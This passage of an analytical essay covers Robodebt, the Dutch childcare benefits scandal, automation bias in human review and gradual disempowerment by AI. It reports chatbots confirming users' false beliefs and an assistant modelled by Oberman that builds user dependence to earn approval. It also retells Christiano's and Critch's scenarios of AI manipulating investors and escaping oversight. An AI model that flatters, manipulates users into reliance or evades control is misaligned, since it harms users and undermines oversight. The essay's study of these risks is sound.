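The five-second pause worked by loosening the coupling between trades. It gave buyers time to notice that prices were too low and kept the selling program from reacting to its own effects. The auction then matched new orders at once instead of letting the fastest trader go first. After the crash, American regulators tried similar pauses for individual shares. If a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. Such pauses are now routine. Interactive Brokers notes that the Chicago exchange's safeguard interrupted trading in index futures several times on 9 April 2025, after news of a pause in American tariffs.

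Such "circuit breakers" have to cover the right part of the system. The futures market stopped and recovered while individual shares were still collapsing, and the stops inside trading firms removed buyers when they were most needed. People who expect a pause can also rush to sell before it begins. China introduced circuit breakers for its whole stock market in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, partly because they seemed to have this effect.

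The pause was only one reason the harm stayed small. PLANSPONSOR reports that exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as errors, which they could do because a share trade is an entry in a record. Investors who had not relied on the same programs could also see that large companies had not lost most of their value in ten minutes, and they had money to buy shares. Knight, by contrast, could stop its own software but had to bear the loss on most of its unwanted trades.

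Many systems are harder to pause than a stock exchange. A power grid has to balance supply and demand continuously, so pausing it would black out its customers. A company can suspend its own AI agents, but it can't recall a confidential file that they have sent to a stranger or suspend the stranger's agents. A hospital or payment network may be able to correct its records later, but patients and shops need the service in the meantime. Where several organisations depend on one another's agents, someone has to decide in advance who may stop all the agents and what people will do by hand until the agents restart.

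## Robodebt and the handover of public decisions to automated systems

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who did not owe it, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The software mainly divided a person's pay by a number of fortnights, so it was not AI in any modern sense. But the government had handed a decision to an automated process, and it kept that process running for years after lawyers and tribunals had explained what was wrong with it. The error took much longer to correct than those of the Flash Crash, when exchanges could cancel the worst trades because almost everyone agreed that they were mistakes.

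The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, spent ten months working out what had happened. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview, which covers most of the scheme's history.

### How averaging created debts

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers report pay to the tax office for a longer period, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, had compared the two records for years. When they didn't match, staff would check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. DHS did this for about 20,000 files a year, choosing those where an overpayment seemed most likely.

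Under Robodebt, DHS planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three tax years, mostly online and without staff. The system asked each person to explain the mismatch. If the person did not reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given and recalculated the benefit for each fortnight in it.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Averaging divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. To keep the sums simple, suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 would get only A$50, so the system calculates an overpayment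 of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. The scheme's 10% penalty raises this to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

Averaging is accurate for someone with a steady wage. It would also have worked for this woman if her employer had reported the exact dates of her job, but employers only had to report the tax year. People on benefits are less likely than most to have steady wages. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, which draws on an expert report for the inquiry, gives the example of students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

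Beach (2026) approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* and put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least. The government claimed this amount from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,100 each on average, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### Why it took four years to stop

Robodebt reversed the burden of proof, so that people had to show a debt was wrong instead of DHS having to show they had been overpaid. Some demands went back five years, although DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some former employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some letters went to old addresses. According to the Royal Commission, the staff who designed the letters deliberately left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would have to respond online. In 2015 trials, only about 40% of people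 made contact. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

The scheme was supposed to save money by doing without the staff who were most likely to notice that someone had worked for only half the year. The government's May 2015 budget counted on A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, mostly from this one, before anyone had evaluated a trial. After that, anyone who wanted to restore the old checks would also have had to explain a budget shortfall. DHS ended up hiring many temporary staff to deal with enquiries, and it became clear that the scheme would never save what the government had promised.

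In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said new legislation would be needed. Less than two weeks after the minister approved further work, the draft proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no legislation was required. In 2018 an outside law firm gave DSS draft advice that averaging was not permissible. DSS never asked for a final version and did not act on the draft.

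The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, intentionally misled DSS officials in 2015 about the use of averaging. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The commission cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, the minister who approved the proposal and later became prime minister. It referred no one to prosecutors because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

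The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's rules met the legal requirements. Ministers then used the report to answer critics, so the investigation left the scheme better protected than before.

Appeals did not stop income averaging either. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled against the practice in March 2017. DHS did not appeal against his rulings or similar ones, and an appeal would have made the cases public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. DHS recalculated the debts of the people who had won but went on averaging everyone else's income, which left wrong debts in place for people who had not appealed. The official who ran its internal reviews later admitted that she had never read one key ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

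Two cases in the Federal Court ended the scheme. After a woman brought the first, DHS recalculated her debt as zero in 2019, hoping this would end the case. But it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who concluded that September that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case and stopped relying on averaging alone in November.

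### Compensation and blame

The government refunded what it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts, and settled a class action for about A$112 million in 2021. The inquiry then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, some of which suggested that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. A second settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026, provides up to another A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so compensation averages about A$3,800 per person before the litigation funder takes its share.

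Under the settlement, people whose money the government took can either accept A$1,750 without providing evidence or ask for an individual assessment. The last payments should arrive by July 2028. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death, if they were close to the person who died.

The New Daily puts Robodebt's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The unlawful debts and the two settlements add up to about that much, so most of the figure is probably money the government was never owed.

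DSS's lawyers had foreseen the problem with Robodebt, so it was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. A single budget measure replaced 20,000 staff reviews a year with hundreds of thousands of automated ones, so DHS did not drift into it over many small steps either. In some ways it is closer to Perrow's account of the 2008 financial crisis, in which powerful people knew about the danger. Yet the National Anti-Corruption Commission also blames a rushed timetable, pressure from a senior manager and "profound ignorance" of social security law in the branch that designed the scheme. It quotes the judge who approved the 2021 settlement, who thought a stuff-up was usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. Deception helps explain how the proposal got past Cabinet and the Ombudsman, but it is less helpful in explaining why so few people in two large departments followed up the tribunal's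 rulings.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and told many to repay all the childcare benefit they had received, sometimes because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Staff examined the highest-scoring applications but did not learn why the model had selected them.

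The Dutch model had a narrower role than the Australian software. It influenced whom officials investigated, but officials decided whether a parent had broken the rules. The demand for full repayment came from a harsh reading of the law, which the highest Dutch administrative court accepted until 2019, so parents could still lose in court. Journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the matter, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

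### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Having a person check each decision may not catch a system's errors, because people tend to accept its output even when they have the information to see that it is wrong. Researchers call this automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 experiment on flight tasks in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had the automation. It also describes judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier practice, so deference to a system does not always last.

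In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice from an AI in 9.0% of trials, compared with 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy. These rates are fairly low, but the experiment did not test whether people notice a problem that the AI does not mention.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found a more worrying pattern among 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI it came from. If 10 recommendations out of 100 are wrong and a reviewer rejects 45 at random, the reviewer will on average catch 4.5 of the wrong ones and overturn 40.5 that were right. An agency that measures oversight by how often staff disagree with the software could easily mistake these rejections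 for careful review.

Automation bias depends largely on who the reviewers are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were paid to finish quickly. All four that found no bias used experts doing their usual kind of work, and other studies of that type found only weak effects.

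The best evidence that oversight can work comes from a randomised trial in which Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) gave an algorithm's risk assessments to child protection workers who were deciding which of 4,681 cases to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The workers directed more investigations towards children at greater risk but did not follow the algorithm mechanically. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

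These workers had relevant experience and a real decision to make. A welfare agency trying to save money may give its staff neither the time nor the authority to make one. At its peak, Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week. Spending two hours on each notice would have required about 1,050 full-time staff, compared with about 44 for a five-minute check.

### Automated decisions in 2025 and 2026

Australia has since given another agency legal authority to automate decisions. In August 2026 Parliament passed a law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people (NDIS, 2026). The Parliamentary Library describes the bill as permitting automated administrative decisions (*National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). The Australian Department of Health gives claims and payments as examples, and says the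 agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they begin (*Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). Separately, the government plans to use an algorithm to determine people's funding. Weisenberger objected in September that nobody had yet validated the algorithm (*I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, 2026).

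Participants in the disability scheme can still appeal formally. The National Disability Insurance Agency's *Quarterly Report* (2026) has a section on reviewable decisions and tribunal cases for July to September. But people could appeal against Robodebt too. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and open their algorithms to independent experts, and that the tribunal publish important rulings. An appeal corrects much more if an agency that loses has to change its rule for everyone.

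In the Netherlands, caseworkers use a tool called Avola to help decide who is eligible for benefits. According to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), the official register of algorithms lists Avola as advisory only, with the caseworker making the final decision. In the study's example of how this safeguard could fail, Avola recommends a refusal because a government record is out of date, and a caseworker who thinks of the software as objective approves the refusal. The example is hypothetical, but staff at an ombudsman's office had raised the problem of outdated records.

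AI can also check an agency's own work before it affects anyone. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a language model that looks for caseworkers' mistakes in American food aid and passes them to human reviewers before the agency authorises payment. The people affected would keep their right to a hearing.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tests a similar idea on lawsuits in which the defendant never replies, like the people who did not answer DHS's letters. An AI assistant that helped reviewers check whether the claimant had met the legal requirements improved their accuracy by 6.0% and reduced the time they took by over 25%. The claimant in these lawsuits still has to prove the case, whereas Robodebt treated silence as a reason to raise a debt.

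The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk and requires effective human oversight of them, as *AllotNet* (2026) notes. *AllotNet*, which concerns humanitarian aid, proposes a stricter rule for its own system, which may queue cases for a person but "may not reject anyone on its own". This rule still leaves a gap because the system can influence which cases people look at. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes more generally that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers.

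### How correction could fail

Robodebt harmed about 1.7% of Australians, but Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophe is roughly 1,900 times as many people. Most of the money was recoverable, though the deaths were irreversible. Similar errors could cause lasting damage to a whole society only if the institutions that eventually stopped Robodebt failed.

The checks on Robodebt came close to failing in 2017, when the tribunal, the Ombudsman and other watchdogs all left the scheme in place. These watchdogs were less independent than they looked. The Ombudsman relied on the Department of Human Services and the Department of Social Services for information, and the same two departments decided what to do about the tribunal's rulings. This shared dependence meant the checks could fail together. The Federal Court was harder to ignore because the government would have had to defend income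 averaging in public.

The court also had a law to apply. If Parliament had made averaging legal, the judges might have had no grounds to reject it, however unfair it was. The Royal Commission thought such a law would have met strong opposition, but legislatures sometimes override court rulings. The Justice and Equity Centre's *NDIS ‘Future Generations’ Bill* (2026) says the disability bill, as introduced, would have reversed a Federal Court ruling on when an impairment counts as permanent.

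People also needed evidence from outside the system to challenge a debt. Some could disprove it with old payslips, and a lawyer could redo the calculation by hand. Checking a complex model's decision in these ways might be impossible. The Human Technology Institute warns that automation can produce decisions whose lawfulness is difficult or impossible to assess. If the appeal body used the same model and records as the agency, it could repeat the mistake.

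A government also has to be able to switch the system off. Australia could abandon averaging with one announcement because officials still knew how to assess income the old way. If an agency has had no trained assessors for ten years, stopping the software could mean stopping everyone's benefits, and a court might hesitate to order that.

Finally, politicians need a reason to act. The inquiry began only after voters had elected a new government in 2022. Accounts of gradual disempowerment imagine a state that no longer depends on its citizens' work or taxes, and such a state might face less pressure to hold an inquiry.

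## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence without a takeover

Australia's government could not ignore the victims of Robodebt forever, partly because it needed Australians to vote for it, pay taxes, staff its offices and cooperate with it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers what would happen if institutions stopped needing people for such things. It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state, and might die out as a result, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. This is one of the few sociotechnical accounts to argue that an existential catastrophe could result.

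### The argument, premise by premise

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that today's institutions broadly produce what people want, though they do not claim that these institutions are just. People influence institutions explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions cannot run without human work and thought. A company has to offer wages that somebody will accept, and an army has to give orders that soldiers will obey. This implicit influence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

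AI could end institutions' dependence on people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI could do nearly all cognitive work better and more cheaply, people would have much less other work to move to. Companies and governments that replaced people would gain an advantage over those that didn't. AI would also probably be better than people at producing whatever institutions already reward, including things that are bad for people, such as addictive entertainment.

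Another premise is that the economy, culture and the state influence one another, so a loss of human influence in one can cause losses in the others. The last is that if people lose enough influence in all three, they can no longer command resources or change outcomes, and eventually may not be able to secure food and shelter.

Workers have bargaining power when the economy depends on their labor. Suppose people do 60% of the work in an economy and machines do the rest. A general strike stops 60% of output, and employers have to negotiate. If people do only 5% of the work, the same strike stops 5% of output, and employers can wait until the strikers run out of money. This assumes that stopping one job doesn't stop others. If the 5% included the only technicians able to restart a power station, a small strike could still stop almost everything. But employers would have a strong reason to automate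 those technicians' jobs.

### Economy, culture and the state

About 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP) goes to workers, a share that has stayed roughly stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee to earn a living, and customers can buy it mainly because they earn wages too. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose their wages unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

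Several pressures push companies to replace workers with AI. Copying software is cheaper than training a person, and minimum wages and workplace safety rules do not apply to AI. If students and employers think AI will soon take over a profession, they stop investing in the skills it requires, which makes replacement more likely. Early wage gains could also be misleading. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

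"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about culture on evolutionary theory. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, which limited how harmful they could become. A belief that led all its followers to starve would disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and consumed much of a society's culture, an idea could thrive without benefiting its human followers. Their early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, these posts entered the training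 data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems. The example shows only a small part of the proposed mechanism, because Sydney did little harm and spread largely through people who found it fascinating.

States have depended on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. This gave rulers reasons to educate people and extend their rights, and it meant police or soldiers could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Such a state could also use AI for surveillance and policing. It could then prevent protests more easily and would no longer rely on officers who might side with the protesters.

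Rentier states are evidence that a state's dependence on its people matters, but they don't show that it is decisive. Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. That may be because its institutions were already strong, or because it still needed its people for almost everything except the oil money. AI could test the second explanation, which oil did not, by reducing the state's need for people in those other areas too.

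### Why the checks may not hold

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. A healthy state might correct the economy, or a healthy culture might correct the state. But the tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both public policy and attitudes to smoking.

A correction can also move the problem somewhere else. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen a generous income. This solves the immediate problem of poverty, but citizens now depend on the state for their living while the state depends less on them. A later government could cut the payments of people who opposed it. Similarly, a state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains more control over what they read.

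These examples are plausible, but they show only that a correction can fail. Whether it does depends largely on its design. A payment that a minister can withdraw gives the state far more leverage over citizens than shares they own outright, although ownership also needs courts willing to enforce it.

### Two earlier versions

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar future six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). In its first half, society goes wrong slowly because AI is best at goals that people can measure. Trial and error can teach a system to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it is much harder to teach a system to help Bob work out whether he should, since nobody can easily check the result. Police forces would similarly use AI to reduce reported crime, and companies would use it to increase profit. At first these measures would track what people wanted,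 but eventually the police might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies might increase profit by manipulating customers.

Christiano thinks people would repair the measures for a while, until the system became too complex for them to understand. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer. Investors would still "own" shares, but their advisers would manipulate them into believing that their money was having an effect. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. The second half of the essay adds AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

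In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the computer scientist Andrew Critch (2021) puts more emphasis on competition. Critch imagines software that automates management. Companies that use it make decisions faster and outcompete the rest. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing then trade mostly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. People enjoy cheap goods for years, and regulators struggle to prove any harm. In the end the companies use up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

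Critch tells the story three times. In one version managers automate their jobs first, and in another engineers do. In the third, banks and regulators try harder to keep up, but countries with looser rules attract the new companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Critch calls competitive pressure a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it leads to much the same result whoever carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The idea is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk, which Critch cites. However, all three stories end in extinction because Critch wrote them that way, so they illustrate what a robust process would be but don't show that competitive pressure is one.

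### AI that replaces people but does not seek power

The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe requires AI that can operate autonomously for long periods and replace people in most jobs, including those of managers, officials and police officers. It does not require AI that wants power, deceives anyone or coordinates with other AI systems. People would hand over each task because doing so was cheaper, faster or more pleasant. The process could continue even if every system did what its user asked, so Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

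The earlier versions involve more misalignment. Christiano presents slow failure as a result of not learning how to make AI do what people intend. In Critch's story, nobody chose the companies' real objectives, which are opaque products of their training. Both scenarios contain misaligned AI under the broad definition in the second *International AI Safety Report*, though the AI need not plot against anyone.

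One can retell the production web story with obedient software. Each board tells its system to stop asking for approval because its rivals' systems no longer wait for it. The boards regret this but can't agree to slow down. This explains why they lose track of what their companies are doing, but it doesn't fully explain why the story ends in extinction. Board members need food and air, and a system that served them would presumably warn them about shortages and help them negotiate with other boards. Either the warnings or the negotiations would have to fail for humans to go extinct.

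*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes by a sympathetic critic, makes this the central objection. It argues that the most convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. The critic accepts that everyone could lose power even if AI were aligned, but guesses, without a calculation, that this is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argues nearly the opposite, that people would keep granting AI more power even after solving alignment, and that humanity would probably not survive this for long.

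### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Researchers can study how individuals hand over judgements to AI, although nobody can yet observe a society that has stopped needing people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the AI company Anthropic's chatbot service. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

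The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could disempower someone. It could give the person false beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. The researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does next. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

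Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer but occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. In some cases the chatbot told users that their suspicions of being stalked by intelligence agencies were "CONFIRMED". In others it wrote full romantic messages for users, with instructions on when to send them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software.

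Some users showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and often to have acted on it. In 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their values. Some had sent a message the chatbot drafted and regretted it at once. These rates are probably too low, since many people would never return to tell the chatbot they regretted something.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the period, even within the high-risk subjects. They could not tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Conversations with signs that users had acted against their values got lower ratings,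 but those with signs that users had adopted false beliefs were still rated above average, perhaps because users did not know the beliefs were false.

This is useful evidence that people sometimes like having their judgement replaced, which matters if companies train AI on users' approval. It is much weaker evidence about institutions. Someone could get excellent advice in every conversation and still lose their job and any influence over government. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two could be connected, because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' decisions reflected human values less well. They did not test this. Their study looked at single conversations, so it can't show whether anyone became more dependent over time.

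### Two models of growing dependence

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models that growth mathematically. An assistant can only give advice, and a person follows it some fraction of the time, *r*. After each round, reliance becomes

*r*′ = (1 − *d*)*r* + *b*(1 − *r*)

where *b* is how strongly the assistant's message builds reliance and *d* is how quickly reliance fades. If both stay constant, reliance settles at *b*/(*b* + *d*). With *b* at 0.04 and *d* at 0.01, for instance, the person ends up following the advice 80% of the time.

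The assistant's reward is the user's approval, which is assumed to rise with reliance. A message that builds dependence is slightly less useful, so it lowers approval now but raises it later. In Oberman's example, such a message lowers approval by 0.1 units and closes 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance, and reliance doesn't fade. Starting from no reliance, the first message therefore adds 0.01 units to every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. The total gain is about 0.097 units over 14 later rounds, which is less than the 0.1 lost, and about 0.102 over 15. The best strategy is therefore to give honest help throughout a 15-round conversation but to build some dependence in a 16-round one. If the relationship has no end, the best strategy under the same formulas is to build dependence for 64 rounds, after which the person follows the advice about 47% of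 the time.

A safety check at launch would miss this, because reliance is low then and grows afterwards. Oberman finds that a firm limit on reliance would protect some of the person's future control, and wiping the assistant's influence often enough would remove the incentive to build dependence. Neither measure would undo the effects of advice the person had already followed.

Oberman's model shows that harm can build up through messages that each look harmless, but it does contain an AI pursuing a goal. The developers chose approval as a stand-in for helpfulness, and building dependence is a good way to get approval. This is closer to the badly chosen measure in the imagined blackout than to a takeover, but it isn't a case of AI doing exactly what people wanted. Sharma and colleagues offer mixed evidence on whether real training has this effect. Users rated potentially disempowering conversations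 more favourably, but when the researchers selected answers with a model of the kind used to train Claude, the share of disempowering answers changed little. Oberman also covers only one person and one assistant. In a whole society, the officials who set a limit on reliance might depend on AI advice too.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies a similar idea to government. AI systems that compete for attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow, serious problems. Governments then move money and experts from prevention to emergencies, and delegate more decisions to AI to save time. Officials lose the ability to question those decisions, and the systems keep applying values that society has outgrown. Past some threshold, rebuilding human expertise becomes too expensive for any government to fund.

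Sahoo's paper is best read as a conceptual argument, although it gives equations and dates. The main equation reduces a government's human capacity by up to 8% a year for delegation and another 9% for disuse. At those rates, capacity halves in less than four years. But nothing in the equation can increase capacity, so Sahoo assumes much of the irreversibility the model is supposed to explain. The estimate that ordinary safeguards would delay the threshold from about 18 years to 25 is therefore weak evidence about real governments. Governments can sometimes regain lost capacity, as the department behind Robodebt did when it had to hire temporary staff. Sahoo's proposal to protect the budgets of agencies that work on prevention is sensible whether or not the dates are right.

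### Capital and votes

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if nobody earned wages, the income from AI would by default go to the people who own the companies. They could have capable AI invest the money for them, and if AI systems somehow earned income of their own, governments could tax more than half of it. On this view, economic power would become much more concentrated, but humans would still hold it.

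Whether it would stay there depends on what ownership means once AI runs the companies. Suppose people control 90% of the world's wealth, which grows by 3% a year after they have spent what they need, while businesses that answer to nobody hold the other 10% and grow by 10%. After 50 years people would be more than four times as rich but control only a quarter of the total, so they would be relatively disempowered without being poor. The weak point is the assumption that some businesses answer to nobody. Competition gives an owner a reason to let AI manage a company without supervision, but not to give up the profits. For the result to hold, either the law must let AI systems own property or owners must lose control in practice, like Christiano's misled investors.

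Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a good reason to doubt that wealth guarantees influence. But the aristocrats lost to other people, and many of their families remained rich, so the comparison is better evidence of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment.

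Pensioners do little paid work, yet political parties compete hard for their support, which suggests that a vote has power even when the voter's labour isn't needed. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and that a government would still need soldiers and officials to cooperate if it cancelled elections. If machines did those jobs, whether elections continued would depend on whoever controlled the machines.

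That answer explains how most people could lose power better than it explains how everyone could. Presidents and the heads of AI companies would still give the orders. For them to lose control too, the machines would have to stop obeying, or competition would have to force them into decisions that none of them wanted. Permanent rule by a few people would still count as an existential catastrophe on Grey and Segerie's definition, but it would differ from a loss of control by everyone because particular people could be blamed for it.

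### Aligned assistants and regulated competition

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that competition would trap the leaders. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so a few dozen people might be able to reach an agreement. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and they could ask truthful AI advisers what would happen if they failed to agree. Ordinary citizens could have AI representatives too. The essay adds that handing decisions to AI might be good for people, since human leaders are often selfish or incompetent.

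This is a strong reply if people choose truthful advisers and listen to them. The same essay describes a future in which they don't. In it, about 20 companies develop leading AI systems, and hundreds more adapt them for customers. People prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies stop investing in truthful ones. Those who use truthful AI become a shrinking minority, and others take their warnings as an insult. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed make this more plausible, but people who rate a flattering chatbot highly might still heed a warning about their own ruin.

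Governments could also limit how far AI replaces people, for instance by requiring human oversight of important decisions or taxing AI revenue to pay for human work. Kulveit and colleagues support such measures but expect most of them to be stopgaps. Companies gain more by evading costlier rules, and a country that adopts such rules alone may lose influence to less careful countries.

The pressure to abandon rules that keep humans in control depends on how much those rules slow economic growth, which nobody knows. Suppose an economy would grow by 5% a year without them. If the rules reduce growth to 4.9%, the economy would be about 3% smaller after 30 years than it would have been, and many countries might accept that. If they reduce growth to 2%, it would be about 58% smaller, and the pressure to abandon them would be enormous. Requiring human approval of every small decision could easily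 impose a cost on that scale. A rule that people must be able to stop or replace a system might slow growth much less, because it doesn't require them to make every decision themselves.

### From lost influence to permanent loss

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that gradual disempowerment is less urgent than the risk of a sudden takeover, because people will understand the problem better as it develops and will have better AI to help them. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that disempowerment would damage people's ability to respond. By the time voters noticed, the government might not need their support, the media might run on AI, and few people might know how to do the work that machines had taken over. This is a reason to act early, but it doesn't show that acting late would fail.

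Competition could block a recovery for a long time, since no country wants to be the first to give up a profitable technology. But bad arrangements that nobody intended have often ended after a war, a financial crisis or a new agreement. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these arrangements collapsed partly because they still needed people and could not survive without supporting them. An automated economy might not need to support people to survive. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, history is a poor guide to how long disempowerment could last, and it can't show that disempowerment would be permanent.

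Dependence is another possible obstacle. In one version of Critch's story, governments could shut down the production web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who rely on them for survival. This doesn't require an AI with a will of its own, because people would resist to protect their food supply. Dependence explains why a sudden shutdown would be terrible, but it doesn't rule out replacing the production web over 20 years. To rule that out, Critch also makes the companies' facilities "well-defended" against everyone who wants to change them. People still have power if they command these defences, and if the machines defend themselves against their owners, the story includes the misaligned agents it was meant to do without.

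For disempowerment to end in extinction, people would also have to lose the resources they need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues argue that human flourishing takes substantial resources, which an economy that no longer served people might use for something else. Suppose it takes 10% of today's output to keep everyone alive. If output grew a hundredfold and prices stayed the same, 0.1% would be enough, and even slight concern for people might save them. But prices might rise, because data centres and power plants would compete with farms for land and energy. People would then need either enough income to pay the higher prices or laws that reserved some land for them, and both depend on the influence they have lost in this scenario.

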